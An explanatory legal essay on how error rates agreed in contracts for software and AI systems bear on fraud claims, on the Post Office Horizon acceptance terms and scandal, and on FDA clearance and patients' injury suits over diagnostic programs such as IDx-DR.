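The leading case on government knowledge is the Supreme Court's *Universal Health Services, Inc. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016). Yarushka Rivera, who was covered by Massachusetts Medicaid, had received counselling at a clinic for five years when she died after a seizure in 2009, aged 17. Her mother and stepfather later learned that only one of the five professionals who had treated her was properly licensed. The supposed psychiatrist who prescribed her medication was a nurse with no authority to prescribe unsupervised. The couple sued the clinic's owner under the Act.

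The clinic's bills listed services such as individual therapy but did not mention the missing licences. The court held that such a bill can be fraudulent if it makes specific statements about a service and omits a violation that makes those statements misleading. It compared the clinic to a seller who tells a buyer about two planned roads near a property but not about a third that might cut across it.

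The violation must also be material, and the court set a demanding standard. A minor violation does not qualify, and the government's option to refuse payment is not enough to make one material. A supplier that hides a 5.1% error rate when its contract allows 5% has broken the contract, but a fraud claim over the extra 0.1 percentage points would probably fail.

The court said that if the government pays a particular claim in full despite actually knowing that the supplier violated certain requirements, that is "very strong evidence" that the requirements are not material. If the government regularly pays claims of that type with the same knowledge and signals no change in its position, that is "strong evidence". Neither kind of payment is an automatic defence, so a court can still find the violation material if other evidence outweighs the payments.

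The court referred to actual knowledge, so buyers are better off than under contract law, where a buyer can lose because it *should* have known about a fault. If an agency never opened a file of test results, that file is much weaker evidence against it in a fraud case than in a contract case, because the agency did not know about the fault when it paid.

### What the supplier believed

The supplier's state of mind matters too. In the Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023), whistleblowers accused two pharmacy chains of overcharging Medicaid and Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for older people. Both programmes often capped payments at a pharmacy's "usual and customary" price. The chains reported their higher retail prices, despite evidence that they believed their discounted prices were the usual ones. An appeals court had ruled for the chains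 because a reasonable person could have read the phrase to mean retail prices. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that knowledge depends on what a company itself believed when it submitted the claim.

If a contract does not state how to weight the groups, "error rate" can be as ambiguous as a "usual and customary" price, as the 0.6% and 2.7% figures from the British police test illustrate. Under an American contract with that gap, a supplier that honestly believes the weighted figure applies can report 0.6% without committing fraud, even if a court later reads the contract differently. If its emails show that it thought the agency meant the 2.7% figure, it may have committed fraud, no matter how reasonable the other reading is.

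A supplier can also create evidence against itself by asking a question and ignoring the answer. Gibson Dunn describes a 2026 Fourth Circuit ruling on a drug manufacturer accused of overstating the lowest price it charged private customers. The manufacturer had asked the government for a wording change so that it would not have to add several discounts together. The government declined and allegedly stressed in later guidance that manufacturers had to add them. The court held that these allegations were enough to suggest that the company knew its figures were probably false, or recklessly ignored the risk.

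It matters when a supplier learns of a flaw because an AI system's performance can change from month to month. If a supplier reports a 5% error rate on its January invoice and learns in March that the true rate is 9%, it was honest in January but would be dishonest to repeat the 5% figure on an April invoice. The agency would need the supplier's dated internal test results to prove when the supplier learned the true rate.

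Lawyers disagree about whether the supplier must also know that the requirement matters to the government. In Bloomberg Law's *An Underused, Powerful Tool Can Fend Off False Claim Act Charges* (2026), defence lawyers argue that *Escobar* requires this knowledge in every case. In *Montcrief*, a 2025 decision about a medical practice that billed Medicare for unfinished work, the Fifth Circuit required it only for misleading omissions, not outright falsehoods. In an omission case, a supplier could therefore use an agency's tolerance to argue both that the flaw did not matter to the agency and that this tolerance led the supplier to believe it did not matter.

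### What an agency accepts when it accepts AI errors

Fina and Suzor, of the law firm Miller Shah, made the broadest version of the tolerance argument in *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* (November 2025). They expect the Act to be essential in policing AI contractors, but they point out that federal agencies buy AI knowing that its performance is uncertain. If the government has implicitly consented to some inaccuracy, a false statement about the program's abilities may not be material. They also expect contractors to argue that a bias or error emerged as the program changed, without anyone at the company knowing.

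This is a real problem for buyers, but *Escobar* concerns a government that pays although it knows that a supplier violated a requirement. An agency can know that all classifiers make mistakes without knowing that this one breaks its contract. Similarly, people who buy used cars know that they can break down, but would still care if the seller had wound back the odometer. How much the agency's tolerance for errors helps the supplier depends on what the supplier did.

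In the earlier example, the program's error rate was 3% for most claimants, 23% for a smaller group and 5% overall. If the supplier promised 5% overall, reports that figure truthfully and has no reason to suspect the gap, the agency has no fraud claim. The supplier would win on falsity and knowledge before a court reached materiality. Its position weakens if its staff suspected a problem and cancelled the group analysis to avoid seeing the result. Under *SuperValu*, a company is deliberately ignorant if it is aware of a substantial risk that its statement is false and intentionally avoids checking.

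A supplier that knows about the 23% error rate but reports only the 5% is much more exposed to a fraud claim, provided the contract covers group results. Suppose it requires the supplier to keep errors below 10% in every large group. An invoice that certifies an overall rate of 5% and omits the 23% resembles the seller's disclosure of two roads but not the third. The agency agreed to one wrong answer in 20 overall, but that is poor evidence that it would have paid for a system that gave wrong answers to nearly one in four people who had just moved house.

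If the contract mentions only the overall error rate, the supplier may have no violation to conceal. The agency would then have to claim fraudulent inducement instead, by showing that the supplier lied to win the contract. A salesperson might have lied by saying that the program worked equally well for everyone while holding results that showed otherwise. Merely saying nothing about how results differed between groups usually would not be fraud.

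The agency's own conduct could still defeat a good case against this supplier. If its analysts found the 23% rate and told the official who approves payments, and that official then paid the next six invoices in full, the supplier would have the "very strong evidence" that *Escobar* describes. The British police chiefs who went back to a match threshold they knew was biased would have had the same problem under American law.

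A buyer's tolerance for errors helps the supplier least when the supplier falsifies the test. Suppose the agency will accept up to 10 errors in 200 claims. The program makes 16, and the supplier changes six answers so that its report shows 10. The agreed limit now hurts the supplier, because it is good evidence that the agency would have rejected the true result. Without an agreed limit, the agency would find it harder to prove that the six hidden errors mattered.

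A supplier that lied about its program's error count might still have an argument if the program would have passed anyway. Suppose the program made eight errors, the supplier reported four, and the agency would have accepted either number. The lie might be material, though, if the agency paid a bonus for low error rates or chose this supplier over one that honestly reported six. Without something like that, the government could struggle to show that the lie influenced payment or caused a loss.

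No court appears to have decided a False Claims Act case about an AI model's accuracy. Fina and Suzor expected that courts would soon have to define falsity for AI, but Gibson Dunn lists no such case among the notable settlements and rulings of the first half of 2026. AI came up differently in a Utah case, where a whistleblower's billing expert relied on generative AI and submitted invented citations and fake government testimony. The court dismissed the suit at the Justice Department's request, according to ArentFox Schiff's *$37 Million FCA Settlement*.

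The closest comparisons are cases against suppliers accused of reporting false measurements. According to Gibson Dunn, two asphalt companies agreed in February 2026 to pay $30 million over federally funded roads in Ohio. The government alleged that they had skipped required tests for more than a decade and submitted data copied from earlier reports. The National Law Review reports a settlement with LOGZONE, a defence contractor whose claimed and audited cybersecurity scores differed by 280 points. Both cases resemble a falsified AI test, but neither produced a ruling on materiality because the companies settled.

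### How courts treat continued payment

Some courts have given great weight to the government's continued payments. In 2014, a Texas jury found that Trinity Industries had defrauded the government by changing the design of its guardrail ends without telling the Federal Highway Administration. The Fifth Circuit threw out the $663 million judgment in 2017, largely because the agency had heard the accusations and, before the trial, had confirmed that the guardrails still qualified for federal money. The Tenth Circuit ruled similarly in 2020 for a Kansas hospital accused of falsifying patients' arrival times in its quality reports. Medicare officials had learned of the accusations and kept paying. So even a claim about falsified measurements can fail if the government shows little interest in the falsification.

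The Third Circuit has ruled both ways, on different facts. In *Petratos v. Genentech* (2017), a whistleblower alleged that a company had concealed safety data about a cancer drug. He essentially conceded that Medicare would have kept paying even with full knowledge, and the court upheld the dismissal of his case. In *United States v. Care Alternatives* (2023), former employees alleged that a hospice had admitted patients without proper records that they were terminally ill. A trial judge had ruled for the hospice because the government kept paying. The Third Circuit sent the case back because the two sides still disputed what the government knew and the judge had treated payment as decisive without properly weighing the other evidence.

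A similar disagreement arose in *Ruckh v. Salus Rehabilitation*, in which a nurse accused a group of Florida nursing homes of inflating the care they billed to Medicare and Medicaid. A jury verdict in 2017 led to a judgment of about $347 million, but the trial judge set it aside because the nurse had not shown that the government would have refused to pay if it had known. In 2020, the Eleventh Circuit restored the Medicare part, about $85 million, trebled to about $255 million, but not the claims about missing care plans. The amount of treatment patients received was central to what Medicare was paying for, while the care plans looked more like paperwork.

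Courts now rely heavily on that distinction in these cases, according to a ten-year review of *Escobar* in The Journal of Federal Agency Action (2026). Judges often ask whether a requirement goes to "the essence of the bargain", a phrase that *Escobar* mentions only in a footnote. The review describes a security contractor whose guards at an Iraqi air base had not met the contract's marksmanship standard. The Fourth Circuit thought it common sense that the government would care whether armed guards could shoot accurately. By contrast, the D.C. Circuit found inflated headcounts on a military logistics contract immaterial because they did not affect the costs billed.

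This helps an AI buyer somewhat. A classifier's accuracy is the main thing the agency is paying for, so a serious misstatement about it is more like supplying guards who cannot shoot than inflating a headcount. The result is still hard to predict because the courts have not agreed on one test. According to The Journal of Federal Agency Action, the outcome can depend on where the case is heard.

Courts also disagree about how specific an invoice must be to support a fraud claim. In the guard case, the contractor's bills listed only guards and hours and did not mention marksmanship, but the Fourth Circuit allowed the claim. The Ninth Circuit requires specific statements about the goods or services. An agency that receives a one-line bill for "classifier, March" might therefore have a fraud claim in Virginia but not in California on the same facts.

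Continued payment can also have several explanations. An agency may not care about a flaw, may have heard an accusation but not yet confirmed it, or may have no other way to process next week's claims. When *Escobar* returned to the First Circuit, the court let the family's case proceed and distinguished hearing an allegation from knowing that a violation had occurred. The whistleblower group TAF argued in its brief, *U.S. ex rel. Escobar v. Universal Health Service II*, that payments made while a fraud suit is pending do not disprove materiality. This seems right for a benefits agency, which cannot switch off its fraud checks the day an engineer files a complaint. But this explanation becomes less convincing after a year or so, especially if the agency has since renewed the contract.

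Minnesota legislators introduced a bill in April 2026 that would establish in state law that paying despite knowing about fraud does not settle materiality, according to Gibson Dunn. *Escobar* already allows that result, so the bill might change less than it appears to.

### Declaring accuracy material in the contract

A buyer might try to avoid this argument by writing into the contract that a requirement is material. This could work before *Escobar*. Akin Gump's *Three Years After Escobar* reports that a number of courts treated the government's statement that a rule was a condition of payment as decisive, whatever the government did in practice. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Escobar*. In its example, a clinic whose health contract required American-made staplers would not commit fraud by using foreign ones merely because the government had the right to refuse payment. A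 requirement can also be material when the contract doesn't mention it, since a gun supplier should know that the guns must fire.

The Trump administration has nevertheless tried to declare materiality by contract in its campaign against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. Executive Order 14173, issued in January 2025, requires contractors and grant recipients to certify that they obey federal anti-discrimination law and to agree that this is material to payment. Executive Order 14398, issued in March 2026, adds a clause against racially discriminatory DEI activities, in which the contractor recognises that compliance is "material to the Government's payment decisions" under the False Claims Act.

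Fox Rothschild doubts that these clauses will work, because calling a term material should carry no more weight than calling it a condition of payment. The government would also need to treat the term as important, for example by auditing contractors and refusing to pay those that break it. No court had ruled on the question when the firm wrote. IBM agreed in April 2026 to pay about $17 million in the first settlement under the administration's civil rights initiative, but the settlement did not produce a court ruling on the question.

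Both sides can cite a more recent Supreme Court decision. *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) concerned a painting company that won bridge contracts by falsely promising to buy paint through a disadvantaged business. The court held that a company can commit wire fraud this way even if the customer loses no money, but it did not settle what makes a promise material. Justice Thomas wrote separately that materiality "does not rest solely on a contract's labels" and doubted that the promise was essential to a contract for bridge repairs. Justice Sotomayor thought it was material under any standard. Granston and colleagues expect defendants to use Thomas's reasoning against the new DEI clauses, since many of those contracts have little to do with hiring.

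An accuracy clause should fare better, because it describes the product itself. Suppose the benefits agency writes that errors above 10% in any named group are material to its decision to pay. The clause would be relevant evidence, though it would not bind a court. The supplier would also find it harder to claim that it did not know the agency cared. The agency would weaken that evidence if it attached the same sentence to every requirement, including trivial ones such as the font size of the monthly report.

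The wording should also require the supplier to report results as well as make promises. Gibson Dunn describes a 2026 Sixth Circuit ruling on Detroit's transport service for disabled passengers. Performance reports measured pickups against a 40-minute window, although federal rules required 30 minutes. Whistleblowers argued that this made the city's yearly certifications fraudulent, but the court ruled for Detroit because the certifications were only promises of future compliance. For the same reason, a supplier's promise to keep errors below 5% could fail to support a fraud claim. The agency would be better protected if each invoice stated that month's measured error rate, overall and for each named group, and how it was measured.

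The agency then has to act on the reported error figures. If the supplier honestly reports on an invoice that 23% of results were errors in a group with a 10% limit, it has concealed nothing, and the agency's remedy is to enforce the contract. Paying in full without objection would weaken that remedy and give the supplier evidence that the limit was never material. The supplier could use that evidence if it were later caught hiding a similar result.

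## Whether a low overall rate protects individuals: the Post Office's Horizon contract

Horizon, which the British Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999, was conventional accounting software, not AI. It is a useful example because its acceptance terms and what followed are public, while the terms on which buyers accept AI systems rarely are. The Post Office agreed to a limit on the rate of faulty accounts, and the supplier later reported a rate one-tenth of that limit. Even so, prosecutors wrongly pursued around 1,000 of the people who ran the branches, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

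ICL Pathway, the supplier, signed the acceptance terms for Horizon. Fujitsu gained the contract by taking over the British computer firm ICL in 1998. According to Computer Weekly, staff at more than 18,000 branches entered sales on a touchscreen while Horizon kept the accounts. Subpostmasters ran the branches, and if a branch had less cash than Horizon calculated it should, the Post Office held the subpostmaster personally liable for the shortfall.

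### Two records that did not match

Every branch sent the Post Office a list of individual transactions and a cash account, which was a weekly summary compiled by the branch's computer. During a trial in about 300 branches in 1999, Post Office staff rebuilt cash accounts from the transactions and compared them with the ones Horizon had sent. The two often disagreed. The Post Office logged the problem as Acceptance Incident 376, a shortcoming that stood in the way of accepting the system.

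The Post Office's *Report on Acceptance Incident Number 376* (1999) explains the main fault. Branch computers sometimes recorded a transaction without its start time or mode (the kind of operation it was). At the end of the day, a collecting program rejected the incomplete record, but the transaction still counted towards the cash account. For example, if a branch took £5,000 in a week and one £50 payment had no start time, the cash account would show £5,000, but the version rebuilt from the collected records would show £4,950.

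In that example, the branch's own account is right. The supplier relied on this point in an analysis that Baines (1999), who handled the contract for the Post Office, sent to its solicitors, and said it had found no sign of a fault in the cash account itself. But the opposite error also occurred when the status of a voucher product changed partway through a week and Horizon left earlier transactions in that product out of the cash account. In *Acceptance Proposal for Acceptance Incident 376*, Dicks (1999), the supplier's customer requirements director, admitted that staff on both sides had failed to realise the change would do this.

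The two sides also disagreed about how common the problem was. The Post Office's check found 89 differences in 20 branches one week, 2,451 in 67 branches the next, and 82 in 22 branches the week after, which meant that between 7% and 22% of the trial branches were affected each week. The supplier put the rate at about 1%, based on six occurrences in two weeks. It had analysed only the incidents that the Post Office formally raised, and the Post Office lacked the staff to raise one for every difference.

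Before the national roll-out began, the Post Office's tester warned on the form that logged the incident that a subpostmaster might have to make good an error that the system had caused.

### What the Post Office accepted

In August 1999, both sides agreed that Horizon had not yet been accepted. A second agreement, dated 24 September, deemed it accepted from that day, although 13 faults, including incident 376, were still open. The Post Office's solicitor, Ostberg (1999), enclosed the signed terms with a letter headed *Documents relating to the Second Supplemental Agreement*. Three days after acceptance, the supplier sent an invoice for £68 million, according to the *Expert Witness Report of Charles Cipione* (2022), written by an IT specialist for the public inquiry into the scandal.

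The agreement allowed discrepancies in at most 0.6% of the cash accounts that the Post Office received between 3 October 1999 and 14 January 2000, with an interim check in November. If the supplier missed this target or certain others, the Post Office could postpone the next stage of the roll-out, planned for 24 January. The limit was therefore a condition for installing Horizon in more branches, not a lasting promise about its performance.

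The supplier estimated that 0.6% came to about 42 faulty accounts over the first six weeks, when relatively few branches had the system. The full roll-out plan covered 18,527 branches, each producing one cash account a week. At the same rate, the whole network would have about 111 faulty accounts a week, or nearly 5,800 a year.

The limit did not restrict how those errors were distributed among branches. If they were distributed at random, each branch would have a 27% chance of at least one faulty account in a year (1 − 0.994⁵²). But the limit also allowed the same 111 branches to have a faulty account every week.

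The size of a mismatch did not affect the count either. Cipione quotes fault tickets from 1999 that record mismatches of £4.16 and £1,450.33, and each would have counted as one faulty account. The comparison also could reveal an error only if the two records differed, so it would miss one where a branch computer put the same wrong amount into both.

### Rules about causes as well as rates

The Post Office had other protections besides the 0.6% limit, and some were better. The agreement barred any discrepancy from a cause that the supplier had already reported as fixed. A single repeat in one branch would break this rule, however low the overall rate. For a new cause, the supplier had ten days to analyse it and submit a plan to correct it. By November, the supplier also had to satisfy the Post Office that a new automatic control would have caught the discrepancies from every new cause found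 by then.

Criteria like these protect an individual much better than a percentage does. Suppose the benefits agency's supplier reports that it has corrected a fault in the address records, but the fault then produces another false fraud flag. The supplier would be in breach even if the classifier's overall error rate was only 3%.

A supplier can avoid the rule against repeats by never declaring a cause fixed, although the ten-day deadline makes that harder. The rule is also hard to apply to a learned model, because many of its errors have no cause that an engineer can identify and remove. The agency could instead define a cause as a pattern of errors that anyone can reproduce, such as false flags on claims with two addresses in the same year.

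The Post Office negotiated several financial protections too:

- Until the new control had proved itself, the Post Office would keep comparing the two records every week. The supplier would pay £228,000 for this, plus £229 for each discrepancy reported to it.
- The supplier would indemnify the Post Office for losses that arose before the new control was in place and that the control would have prevented. This indemnity counted towards an overall cap on the supplier's liability, and it excluded losses that the Post Office could have avoided by running its weekly check properly.
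- Delay in using a right would not waive it. The buyer of the dishwashers without detergent dispensers could have used such a clause.

However, the supplier had to make only "reasonable endeavours" to carry out its plans to fix the 13 open faults, even where a plan seemed to impose an absolute duty.

A separate change to the contract, signed the same day, dealt with individual errors. The supplier had to hold back any faulty record it caught, correct it, and report the correction and any assumptions behind it to the Post Office. It also had to pay £150 for each error found after transmission and £100 for each one caught before. At one error per account, 111 faulty accounts in a week would have cost it at most £16,650.

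That money was compensation for the Post Office's paperwork. The terms did not require either company to tell the subpostmaster that Horizon had got the account wrong. That omission seems more serious than the choice of 0.6%.

### A fault too rare to fix quickly

Error rates had already affected the supplier's priorities that summer. The supplier understood the cause of incident 378, a related problem with the integrity of cash account data, but did not intend to fix it as a priority because it occurred so rarely. The incident appears in a table from a workshop on 4 August 1999, which the Post Office's Meagher (1999) attached to *Matching acceptance criteria to acceptance incidents*.

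A fault that seems rare in a trial can be frequent across a full network. The planned network was about 62 times the size of the trial, so a fault that affected one trial branch every ten weeks would affect about six branches a week nationwide. The low priority did not last, since the September agreement required the supplier to install a diagnostic tool for incident 378, find the root cause and fix it. In November, the supplier reported that it had improved the code but had not yet captured an instance of the fault.

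Splitting a fault into several incidents can also make it look smaller. Meagher wrote in his covering note that the Post Office could have split incident 211, in which a branch's receipts and payments did not balance, into five incidents, one for each requirement it broke. He warned that this might reduce the severity from medium to low. The same kind of split can make one common fault look like five rare ones, so an AI buyer that grades failures by how often each type occurs should watch for it.

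### The reported rate of 0.06%

In January 2000, the supplier reported that only 0.06% of cash accounts contained discrepancies, a tenth of the permitted rate. At that rate, about 11 accounts a week would contain discrepancies across the full network.

The figure did not measure how many accounts were wrong at the time. The supplier had said that its measurements from 2 December to 12 January would exclude errors that would have been prevented by planned controls on reference data, the product information sent to branches. Those errors had been a large part of the problem in October. Excluding them may have been a fair way to predict performance after the controls arrived. The September agreement contained no such exclusion, although the two sides may have agreed to it later.

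In February, the supplier was answering a Post Office letter questioning whether it had found and reported every discrepancy it should have. The supplier admitted in its monthly report that poor reports "greatly hampered" the staff who looked for discrepancies. By then, the Post Office's acceptance manager had left the project and handed the remaining work to ordinary operations. Cipione could not establish exactly how incident 376 came to be closed.

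He also reviewed 127 fault tickets about receipts and payments that did not balance. In 45% of them, the final recorded cause was Horizon's design or development, and 29% took nine weeks or more to close. His team had searched for tickets of this kind, so the percentages don't measure how often Horizon failed. But the tickets show that the supplier's own engineers were attributing false balances to the software during the roll-out.

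In one of Cipione's illustrations, based on a documented fault, Horizon triples the balance that a branch brings forward from the previous week, turning £5,500 into £16,500. Anyone who did not know about the error would see a shortfall of £11,000.

### Why a low rate is weak evidence against one person

Even if the 0.06% figure was accurate, it would have been little help to a subpostmaster with one of the 11 faulty accounts. It could also have misled anyone who had to decide whether that person was a thief.

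Suppose that in a given week Horizon creates a false shortfall in 11 of the 18,527 branches, and that 11 other subpostmasters take money. Horizon's accounts are correct for 99.94% of branches, but half of the 22 shortfalls are false. An investigator who assumes that each subpostmaster with a shortfall is guilty because the system is hardly ever wrong would be wrong half the time.

These numbers are invented, and the discrepancies in incident 376 were not the same as false shortfalls, so nobody can work out from 0.06% how many subpostmasters were innocent. The acceptance test did not measure the comparison that matters, which is how many shortfalls come from the software and how many from theft or mistakes at the counter. A benefits agency would face the same problem if it treated a classifier's 95% accuracy as a 95% chance that a flagged claimant had committed fraud.

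### What happened to the subpostmasters

Subpostmasters complained about Horizon from the beginning. At a meeting in June 1999, some leaders of their federation feared that "a tragedy was not far away", according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office and subpostmaster federation given huge red flag over Horizon problems*. The Post Office denied for years that the software could cause unexplained shortfalls, but the High Court found in 2019 that it could. The Post Office agreed to pay £57.75 million to settle with the more than 500 subpostmasters who had brought the case.

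The public inquiry published the first volume of its report in July 2025. According to The Independent, the inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, was satisfied that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could produce errors. He found a "real possibility" that 13 people had taken their own lives because of their experiences.

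That volume covered the human cost and compensation. The other five, which cover Horizon's history from its origins, were still some months from completion when Williams (2026) issued his *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* in July. Headlines collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* up to 1 December 2026 did not mention them, so the inquiry has not yet published its full account of the 1999 acceptance decisions.

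On the existing evidence, the 0.6% limit helps explain how Horizon reached the whole network with known faults, but not the convictions. The September agreement did not make subpostmasters liable for discrepancies or treat a cash account as proof of theft. The limit was a written acknowledgement that some accounts would be wrong, which would have helped any defendant whose prosecution relied on a cash account.

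A stricter limit would have exposed fewer people to false shortfalls, but some would still have had them. Even with the limit at 0.6%, the Post Office could have kept most of the harm to corrected accounts and wasted time by honestly investigating each disputed shortfall and disclosing the known faults. Instead, it demanded the money and prosecuted people, which turned accounting errors into debts and criminal records. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) also lists the prosecution strategy separately from what executives knew about the system's problems.

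The acceptance terms may still have made wrongful prosecutions easier. The Post Office's weekly comparison was an independent check that might have supported a subpostmaster's story. Under the agreement, the Post Office could stop the comparison after four consecutive weeks in which it found nothing that the supplier's new control had missed. A buyer that wants to protect individuals should keep such a check as long as it uses the system's output against them.

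### Whether Fujitsu has paid

The British government has set aside £1.8 billion for compensation. By October 2026, it had settled 87% of claims and the total had passed £1.7 billion, according to Lloyd (2026), in *Post Office scandal*.

Fujitsu does not appear to have contributed so far. Its European director, Paul Patterson, told MPs in January 2026 that the company had a moral obligation to contribute but would not decide how much until the inquiry finished. He also said that Fujitsu had set nothing aside in its accounts, that an interim payment would be inappropriate, and that no minister had ever given him a figure (Business and Trade Committee, *Post Office Horizon scandal*, 2026, transcript).

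The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, told Computer Weekly that negotiations should start from an equal split, or £900 million each on a £1.8 billion bill. The Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reports that the committee urged Fujitsu in June to make an interim payment immediately. A headline on 11 November suggested that a decision on the contribution would come "very soon".

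This discussion is about a moral obligation, even though the Post Office had many rights in its contract. The 1999 indemnity, however, covered only problems that arose before the new control was in place, so it would not cover most of the later prosecutions. English law also generally allows six years to sue for breach of contract, with some extra time if the other side concealed the facts. The no-waiver clause would not extend that deadline.

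Byrne also cited an August 2006 contract under which, he said, Fujitsu had to fix Horizon's defects and was liable for losses that its errors caused. Patterson did not dispute that the document existed, and he agreed that there had been bugs from the start. He did not know whether anyone had told the subpostmasters about them when they were defending themselves.

But a promise to cover the buyer's losses is of little use to individuals if the buyer passes those losses on to them. If Horizon wrongly showed an £11,000 shortfall and the subpostmaster paid it, the Post Office would have no loss to claim from Fujitsu and little financial reason to look for the fault. A benefits agency that recovers "overpayments" from wrongly flagged claimants would be in the same position. Its contract could require the supplier to pay for each confirmed false flag, whether or not the agency lost money, and require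 that the claimant be told of the error as well as the agency.

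## Whether clearing a medical device settles later claims about its errors

A hospital's rights against the supplier of a diagnostic program come from their contract, though the FDA has usually reviewed the program's errors before the sale and a supplier facing a claim will point to that review. Patients whom the program misdiagnoses had no say in the contract or the review.

### Three routes to market

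Most devices reach the US market by the 510(k) route. The maker must show that its product is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. A new X-ray program might do this by matching an older program's sensitivity and specificity on stored images. The route does not require tests on new patients, yet nearly all AI devices have used it, according to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025).

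The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. The maker must show directly that the device is safe and effective. If the FDA agrees, it writes special controls (rules for that type of device), and later products can use the device as their predicate.

Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices, such as artificial heart valves. The maker must provide reasonable assurance, usually from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective. The Supreme Court noted in 1996 that the FDA spent about 1,200 hours on a premarket approval review and about 20 on a 510(k) review.

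None of the three routes has a standard pass mark for accuracy. In a 510(k), the predicate sets the standard, so the standard can slip. If each new program could be two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate and still count as equivalent, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 82% in four generations. The FDA might well object before then, but *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* gives a related warning that gaps in evidence can pass from one predicate to the next.

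FDA rules also treat a device as misbranded if its maker suggests that 510(k) clearance amounts to official approval. A hospital should therefore not read "FDA-cleared" in a sales brochure as a promise about accuracy.

### IDx-DR: a test with goals set in advance

IDx-DR is a program that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. The program reads photographs taken in a primary care office and decides whether the patient needs a specialist, without a doctor interpreting the images. In April 2018, the FDA authorised it through the De Novo route, making it the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised.

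*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision. The maker, IDx, discussed its goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity with the FDA beforehand. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 primary care offices. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, more detailed images, and expert readers in Wisconsin graded them without seeing the program's output. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software and kept the results from the company until the end.

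Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease. The program missed 25 of them and wrongly flagged 65 of the 621 others. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, both above the goals. Its overall error rate was 11%, compared with 24% for a program that never flagged anyone.

The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below 85%. A program with a true sensitivity of 82% would have about one chance in eight of scoring 85% or more on 198 cases. To pass its formal test, the trial only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75% or less and a specificity of 77.5% or less. That may be a sensible standard for a regulator deciding whether to allow sales, but a hospital whose contract promises "at least 85%" should not assume that the FDA has confirmed that figure.

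Abràmoff and colleagues found that race, ethnicity and sex had no significant effect on the device's sensitivity or specificity, though specificity was higher in people over 65. This is better evidence than most AI devices have, but it does not show that the device performed equally well for each group. The trial included 231 Black participants with complete results. If about a quarter of them had the disease, as in the trial as a whole, the device's sensitivity for them would have to differ from its sensitivity for everyone else by roughly 10 percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant.

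Seventy-three participants lacked complete results, including 12.8% of Black participants but only 6.1% of white participants. The paper reports no significant difference by race, but a simple comparison of these two groups shows that a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 1,000 times if race made no difference. Cataracts and other lens problems were much more common among the 73 and may explain part of the gap.

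In 33 of these cases, the program reported that the pictures were not good enough, and 10 of those people had the disease. If a hospital counted all 10 as missed, sensitivity would fall from 87.4% (the unadjusted figure) to 83.2%, below the goal. IDx could fairly object that these patients were not falsely reassured, because a report of poor pictures is a reason to refer them. Both ways of counting are defensible, so the contract should specify which one applies. The choice also matters in ordinary use, since *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* found that sensitivity and specificity both fell when the researchers included patients with missing or unreadable pictures.

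Earlier tests could also mislead a buyer. A nearly identical version of the program had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images, about 10 percentage points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the better reference images in the new trial and partly to beginners taking the photographs, which will also happen in a hospital.

### What injured patients can still claim

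At the trial's rates, a clinic that screened 1,000 people, 200 of them with the disease, would miss about 26 of those 200. Whether one of those 26 could sue the maker depends a good deal on the device's regulatory route to market.

Federal law bars states from imposing device requirements that differ from, or add to, the FDA's. A damages award can count as such a requirement, because a company that loses in court has to change its product or keep paying. Device makers therefore argue that federal review blocks injury suits under state law.

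The Supreme Court largely rejected that argument for 510(k) devices in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). Lora Lohr's pacemaker had failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. The FDA had used the 510(k) process to clear the wire that connected the pacemaker to her heart. The court held unanimously that she could sue over the design, because the FDA had only found the wire equivalent to older ones and had not required any particular design. A five-justice majority also let her claims about manufacturing and warnings proceed, because the federal rules on those subjects applied to devices of every kind.

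*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) reached the opposite result for devices with premarket approval. A balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure on the label. The FDA had approved the catheter's design and label in detail, and the maker needed permission to change them in ways that affected safety. The court held, eight to one, that a jury could not impose a different standard. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's requirements and state law provides a remedy for the same failure.

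Justice Scalia's reasoning in *Riegel* is close to the suppliers' argument about agreed error rates. A jury sees the person a device hurt, he wrote, but not the patients who benefited from it. The FDA weighs both the harm and the benefit, and it had allowed a heart pump for children although fewer than half of those who used it survived. Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter, did not believe Congress had meant to take away injured patients' remedies when it passed a law to protect patients.

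Scalia's point is weaker for most AI devices, because nearly all of them were cleared by 510(k) and few went through that kind of review. *Lohr* is usually the more relevant case for them. Neither ruling dealt with De Novo. A company like IDx could cite *Riegel* and argue that the FDA examined its program directly and wrote special controls for it. A patient could answer, citing *Lohr*, that those controls leave the maker free to choose the design.

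A patient who is allowed to sue must still prove that the program was defective or the maker careless, and that an earlier diagnosis would have saved some sight. A single missed case proves little when everyone expects the test to miss one case in eight. The tolerated error rate therefore helps the maker even though the patient never agreed to it. It would help much less if the patient belonged to a group in which the program missed half of all cases and the maker knew this.

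Another restriction comes from *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), in which the Supreme Court held that patients cannot bring a state-law claim for fraud on the FDA. If a maker won clearance with false test results, the FDA is mainly responsible for punishing the deception.

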